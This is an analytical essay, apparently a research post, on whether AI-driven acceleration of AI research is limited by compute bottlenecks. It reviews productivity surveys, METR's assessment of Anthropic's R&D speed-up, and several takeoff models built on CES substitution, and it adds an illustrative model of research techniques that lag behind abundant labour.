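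People's estimates of their own productivity are a less reliable guide. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then.

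Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for such a gap is that people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. Epoch AI similarly warns about measuring time saved by how long people would need to reproduce AI-assisted work, because without AI they would have built less.

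Controlled trials would settle more of this, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) found in a later trial that developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. The lower pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, probably also put some of them off.

### Faster research and faster progress

Because compute is a bottleneck, researcher uplift speeds up progress less than proportionally. Greenblatt suggests that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

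This formula is hard to distinguish from one with a severe bottleneck using present data. In a CES function with equal weights, if σ between labour and compute is 1, 2.83 times the labour gives a pace of 1.68, and there is no speed ceiling. With the manufacturing value of ρ = −0.4, the pace is 1.59 and the ceiling is 5.7. With σ = 0.5, the pace is 1.48 and the ceiling is 2. Because the paces are so close, a laboratory whose research sped up by half might still be unable to tell whether another million researchers would achieve anything.

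The most detailed measurement of overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models.

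METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, that speed-up would require a researcher uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that compute for experiments stayed the same.

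METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Compute for experiments is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, the company had every reason to give them more chips. If both inputs grew by the same factor K, the formula gives

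K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

A 1.7-fold speed-up would then need a researcher uplift of only 1.7, and AI labour would account for 55 percent of the contribution that METR attributed to AI, or about 44 percent of the acceleration. This argument relies on the company's incentives, so it is less convincing than figures for compute used for experiments would be. But it shows the main weakness of this evidence for the reply that research can be reorganized, which is that progress could double because researchers used AI to run many more experiments on a growing stock of chips, without learning to get more from each chip.

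METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year is weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, because it concerns a company that can still buy chips and move the ones it has from other uses.

Anthropic has been slightly more cautious than METR. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that this threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier pace, plausibly because of AI rather than more compute. In its *Review of the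 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### What researchers say about compute

Eleven of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned compute as a possible limit on automating AI research. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. The concern was common, but the count doesn't measure how serious the researchers thought it was. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predate most of the changes at Anthropic.

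One researcher at an AI company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could judge their own answers. A computer science professor expected companies to remove people from the process as soon as they slowed it down. If both are right, human approval would not delay research for long, and compute would limit the speed of more of the remaining steps.

Ten interviewees pointed out that companies must choose between using chips for research and using them to serve customers. One former AI company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company that believed this could move chips from customers to research much faster than it could build a data centre. But OpenAI, which split its compute about equally between development and customers in 2025, could at most double its development compute this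 way. Anthropic, which spent less than a third of its compute budget on customers in early 2026, could increase its development compute by less than half.

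## How takeoff models represent substitution that changes over time

Forecasters use takeoff models to simulate how quickly AI could advance once it does much of its own research. Each model has to specify how cognitive labour and compute combine. If laboratories can reorganize research around scarce compute, that rule should change during the simulation. None of the models described here changes it directly, but most weaken bottlenecks in other ways, such as by letting researchers' judgement improve or by shifting more tasks from people to AI.

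### Why a speed ceiling does not rule out an explosion

Most of these models use some version of the same equation for software progress:

growth rate of S = constant · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the quality of AI software, and R is the research input that labour and compute produce together. As in Whitfill and Wu's equation, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and λ is 1, a laboratory whose software becomes four times as good needs twice the research input to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

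The CES formula gives R for fixed amounts of labour and compute. A takeoff also depends on how better software changes R. Suppose software doubles every three months today, and a laboratory then gets enough automated researchers to reach the manufacturing speed ceiling of 5.7. The next software doubling takes 16 days. If β is 0.5 and R can't rise any further, each later doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before, and software improves about 110-fold in a year.

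Suppose that better software also improves the researchers' judgement, so that R rises in proportion to S^0.6. Each doubling then takes 7 percent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some physical limit first. The CES function has the same ρ and the same ceiling in both cases, so those numbers alone can't determine whether progress accelerates.

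### Cobb-Douglas from the start

Davidson and Houlden use the simplest rule. They hold compute for experiments fixed, let cognitive labour grow in proportion to software, and set the elasticity between the two at 1:

R = K^α · L^(1 − α)

The returns to software research are then

r = λ(1 − α)/β

Progress accelerates when r is above 1. If λ is 1, β is 0.4 and the weights are equal, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes 5 percent longer. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assume that r falls as software approaches its limit, which they put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated research.

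The long-run elasticity in Jones's theory is 1, so using that value from the first day means assuming that research techniques adapt immediately.

The simulation begins with a sudden jump in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. With 900 times the cognitive labour, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. This estimate may already include some reorganization. In one survey that Davidson and Houlden used, five researchers guessed the overall speed-up in AI progress, and the geometric mean of their guesses was fivefold. When asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, they gave answers that implied a 14-fold speed-up. The researchers may have counted overlapping gains twice, or they may have overlooked some changes in working methods when they gave a single number.

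It is also hard to infer the elasticity from the size of the first jump. In a CES function with equal weights and ρ = −0.25, multiplying labour by 900 raises the pace to 8.2, close to the median estimate. The function's ceiling is 16, so more labour could at most double the pace again. Davidson and Houlden's formula can produce the same eightfold jump without any ceiling.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

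AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, divides cognitive labour into coding and research taste. Coding combines with compute to produce experiments, and taste determines how much each experiment is worth:

R = T · [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

T is research taste, K is compute for experiments and L is coding labour. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which makes the elasticity of substitution, σ, about 0.87. The exponents on compute (0.65) and coding labour (0.5) represent diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as 4.5 times as much and a hundred times the coders count as ten times as many.

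With equal weights and ρ = −0.155, a thousand times the labour would give a pace of 13 without the discount for parallel labour, but only 4.5 with it. The forecasters are also very unsure of the ceiling, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 201 for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour.

Better research taste can raise that ceiling. In the model, a median human researcher has a taste of 1, and one at about the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. If unlimited coding labour could speed up research 20-fold at a taste of 1, the limit at a taste of 3.7 would be 74-fold. AI systems' taste improves as software gets better, so the ceiling keeps rising even though ρ stays the same.

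This can produce what the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate. It happens when

m > β

where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software. Neither ρ nor the ceiling appears in this condition, because taste multiplies everything inside the CES bracket. The condition held in 38 percent of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving.

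Taste is an imperfect stand-in for reorganization. It depends on how capable the AI systems are, so running a million more copies of the same system doesn't raise it, but in Jones's theory a laboratory could use those copies to make a compute-saving technique worthwhile. The model also divides compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages, so a simulated laboratory can't respond to a shortage by moving chips from one use to another.

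Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, writes that a shift toward research that depends less on compute "isn't modeled" and might speed up a takeoff. This is one of his two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts. For the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, he raised the chance of taking less than a year from 26 to 30 percent, and less than three years from 43 to 60 percent. His other reason, the automation of hardware research and the wider economy, accounts for much of the second increase, so his adjustment for reorganization seems fairly small.

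### What the 2026 updates changed

The forecasters have since added a delay to the model. A simulated company now has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better software, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Simulated researchers still never learn to do the same research with less compute and more labour, except through better research taste.

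By November the model's forecasts had proved too low. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In these, the median date for an AI system that makes human AI researchers obsolete was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that implies slower growth since then.

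This filtering cannot show whether substitution is improving, because ρ is constant within every simulation. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error in its parameters and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. A speed-up of 1.7 is also compatible with both mild and severe bottlenecks, so an error in how the model treats substitution could go unnoticed until labour is far more abundant than it is now.

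METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a simpler model based on the same one, but with deliberately conservative assumptions and later dates. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate, so it is weak evidence about what a laboratory could do with a fixed stock of chips.

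### Automating more of the work

Other models divide work into many tasks that complement one another. People and AI are perfect substitutes within any task that AI can do, but too little work on one task holds back total output. As AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, the bottleneck weakens even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks stays the same.

Tom Davidson applied this approach to AI takeoff in 2023. As *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains, his model uses three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute at a given level of automation:

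output = productivity × CES(capital, labour, effective compute; share of tasks automated)

In the median simulation, AI went from being able to do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy to being able to do all of them in 3.6 years. The median date for full automation was 2045. AI Futures Project reports that the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since the original estimate.

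Charles Jones, whose earlier work supplies the theory of changing techniques, has also studied automation in this way. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity between tasks below 1 and let firms use whichever of capital and labour is cheaper for each task. The whole economy then behaves like a familiar CES function:

Y = [(BK)^((σ − 1)/σ) + (AL)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

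K is capital, L is labour, and B and A are their respective productivities. Both productivities depend on which tasks firms have automated. If wages rise, firms automate more tasks, so B and A change. Jones and Tonetti point out that σ is then no longer the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Firms can replace labour both by changing how much of each task they do and by changing whether people or machines do it, so the overall elasticity is higher than σ.

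This is a clear example of short-run and long-run substitution in a model with a constant σ. It also seems to matter in practice. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have had essentially no productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Their estimates are very preliminary, and they consider the weakest part to be their measure of automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT.

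Even so, bottlenecks make future growth accelerate slowly in the simulations. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 percent higher by 2060. It follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not humans keep doing a few tasks forever. But the model describes an economy in which machines improve quickly and labour is scarce. In a software intelligence explosion, thinking would be abundant and experiments scarce, so laboratories would instead have to shift tasks from experiments to thinking.

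### A ceiling that rises with automation

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the task approach to AI research. Here h is the share of research tasks that only people can do, L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in human equivalents:

R = [(1 − h)^(1/σ) · X^((σ − 1)/σ) + h^(1/σ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

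With unlimited AI labour, R approaches L · h^(−1/(1 − σ)). Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, and notes that Davidson's 2023 model and two similar ones use values between 0.5 and 0.67. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Output with AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour |
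|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 23 | 35 |
| 10% | 68 | 366 |
| 1% | 101 | about 134,000 |

The ceiling rises enormously while σ stays at 0.61. In the bottom row, output is limited by the supply of AI labour instead. For this reason Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires two things. AI systems must become efficient enough to supply more and more labour from the same chips, and they must also keep taking over the tasks that only people can do:

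λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When AI technology improves by one percent, AI labour per chip rises by η percent and the human-only share falls by μ percent. The efficiency and capability conditions each hold when the ratio of their left side to their right side is above 1. The central estimates of this ratio are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both 95 percent intervals include values below 1. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from sparse historical data.

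The elasticity has little influence on the result. Knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45 percent for the rate of efficiency progress. Even if tasks had to be done in rigid proportions (σ = 0), the central estimate for capability would be 1.35, still above 1. A fixed elasticity is therefore a minor obstacle if the share of scarce tasks shrinks quickly enough.

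That result does not answer the compute objection, because Tadepalli models the compute that runs automated researchers but explicitly leaves out the compute that experiments need. The same math might apply to experiments if researchers could keep reducing the share of research that depends on them. At σ = 0.61, halving that share would raise the ceiling about sixfold. But the estimates of how quickly AI takes over human tasks are not evidence of how quickly researchers could learn to do without experiments.

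### Fixed elasticities and indirect improvement

| Model | Inputs | σ | What can weaken a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | capital, labour and effective compute | 0.5 to 0.67 between tasks | automation of more tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden | cognitive labour and experiment compute | 1 | no ceiling to begin with |
| AI Futures Model | coding labour and experiment compute | 0.87 | better research taste |
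| Jones and Tonetti | capital and labour | below 1 between tasks | automation of more tasks |
| Tadepalli | human and AI researchers | 0.61 between tasks | automation of more tasks |

Models can also represent changing substitution indirectly by letting better software reduce the compute each experiment needs, as a commenter proposed for Whitfill and Wu's equations. As with taste, the pace of progress can then rise above the original ceiling while ρ stays constant.

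These routes can have the same effect as reorganization on the speed of research, but they depend on different things. Taste improves as AI systems become more capable, and experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Techniques adapt as researchers find ways to use abundant labour, which takes time even after the labour arrives. A model needs some measure of that delay to test Davidson's suggestion that the short run would hardly be noticeable.

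### An illustration with techniques that lag behind

Jones's formula for output with changing techniques makes it possible to add such a delay. The following calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. It keeps the assumptions of the earlier hundredfold example, with compute fixed at 1, equal weights and a short-run ρ of −1. L is the laboratory's cognitive labour, and L\* is the amount of labour that suits its present techniques. The pace of research is

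pace = 2√L\* / (1 + L\*/L)

If the techniques fit perfectly (L\* = L), the pace is √L. Even with unlimited labour, the pace can't exceed 2√L\*, but this ceiling rises as techniques adapt.

Suppose that techniques close the gap at a rate proportional to its size on a logarithmic scale:

growth rate of L\* = θ · ln(L/L\*)

The average delay is 1/θ, so θ is 12 a year if techniques lag by a month. When labour grows steadily at rate g, the gap widens until techniques are improving just as fast as labour is growing. It settles at g/θ. The pace, as a fraction of what a fully adapted laboratory would achieve, is then

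1/cosh(g/2θ)

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). For labour that grows tenfold a year, g is ln 10, or about 2.3.

| Average lag of techniques | Loss of pace if labour grows tenfold a year | Loss if labour grows a thousandfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| one week | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| one month | 0.5% | 4% |
| three months | 4% | 28% |
| six months | 15% | 66% |
| one year | 43% | 94% |
| two years | 80% | 99.8% |

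With tenfold growth, a lag of a few weeks hardly matters, as Davidson suggests, but a lag of a year cuts the pace by almost half. A lag that long is possible if every new technique needs a large training run to confirm it.

Under steady growth, the lag reduces the pace of research by a constant percentage, so the pace still grows at the same rate as it would without a lag. With tenfold growth and a one-year lag, the laboratory works at the pace a fully adapted laboratory would have reached about six months earlier. With a two-year lag, it is about 17 months behind.

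Automated researchers might also arrive all at once. If labour jumps 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the pace of research only doubles at first, because the old techniques can at most double it. The pace reaches 16 times its original level after one average lag and 27 times after two, approaching 30. In this case the sceptics are right about the first days or months, and only θ determines how long they stay right.

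### When growth accelerates

Growth accelerates during an intelligence explosion, so the gap keeps widening. With a three-month lag, the loss rises from 4 percent to 28 percent as labour growth speeds up from tenfold to a thousandfold a year. Eventually the gap is so wide that extra labour adds almost nothing at first, and the pace follows the moving ceiling, 2√L\*.

The lag also changes the shape of an explosion. Suppose that labour grows in proportion to software and that there is no duplicated work (λ = 1). Without a lag, progress accelerates if β is below ½, and software would become infinitely good in a finite time. With a lag, progress still accelerates under the same condition, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time, because techniques can't catch up instantly. Instead, the logarithm of software quality eventually grows exponentially, at the rate

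θ(1 − 2β)/(2β)

If β is 0.3, the number of doublings so far doubles about once per lag. This is still an extremely fast explosion if the lag is one month, but if the lag is two years, it is slow enough that growth in the stock of chips would matter a great deal.

The rule for closing the gap is optimistic about adaptation, because it assumes that techniques improve faster whenever the gap is wider. A laboratory that needed experiments to find each new technique might have a maximum speed of adaptation, however many researchers it had. If L\* could grow at most tenfold a year while labour grew a hundredfold a year, the pace would eventually rise about threefold a year instead of tenfold, and the loss would approach 100 percent.

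All of these results assume a long-run elasticity of 1. If it is 0.83 instead, even a laboratory that adapts immediately can never exceed a pace of 32, and with a thousand times today's labour it reaches only 10. With the same labour, a laboratory with a long-run elasticity of 1 would reach about 18, even if its labour had grown tenfold a year and its techniques lagged by a full year.
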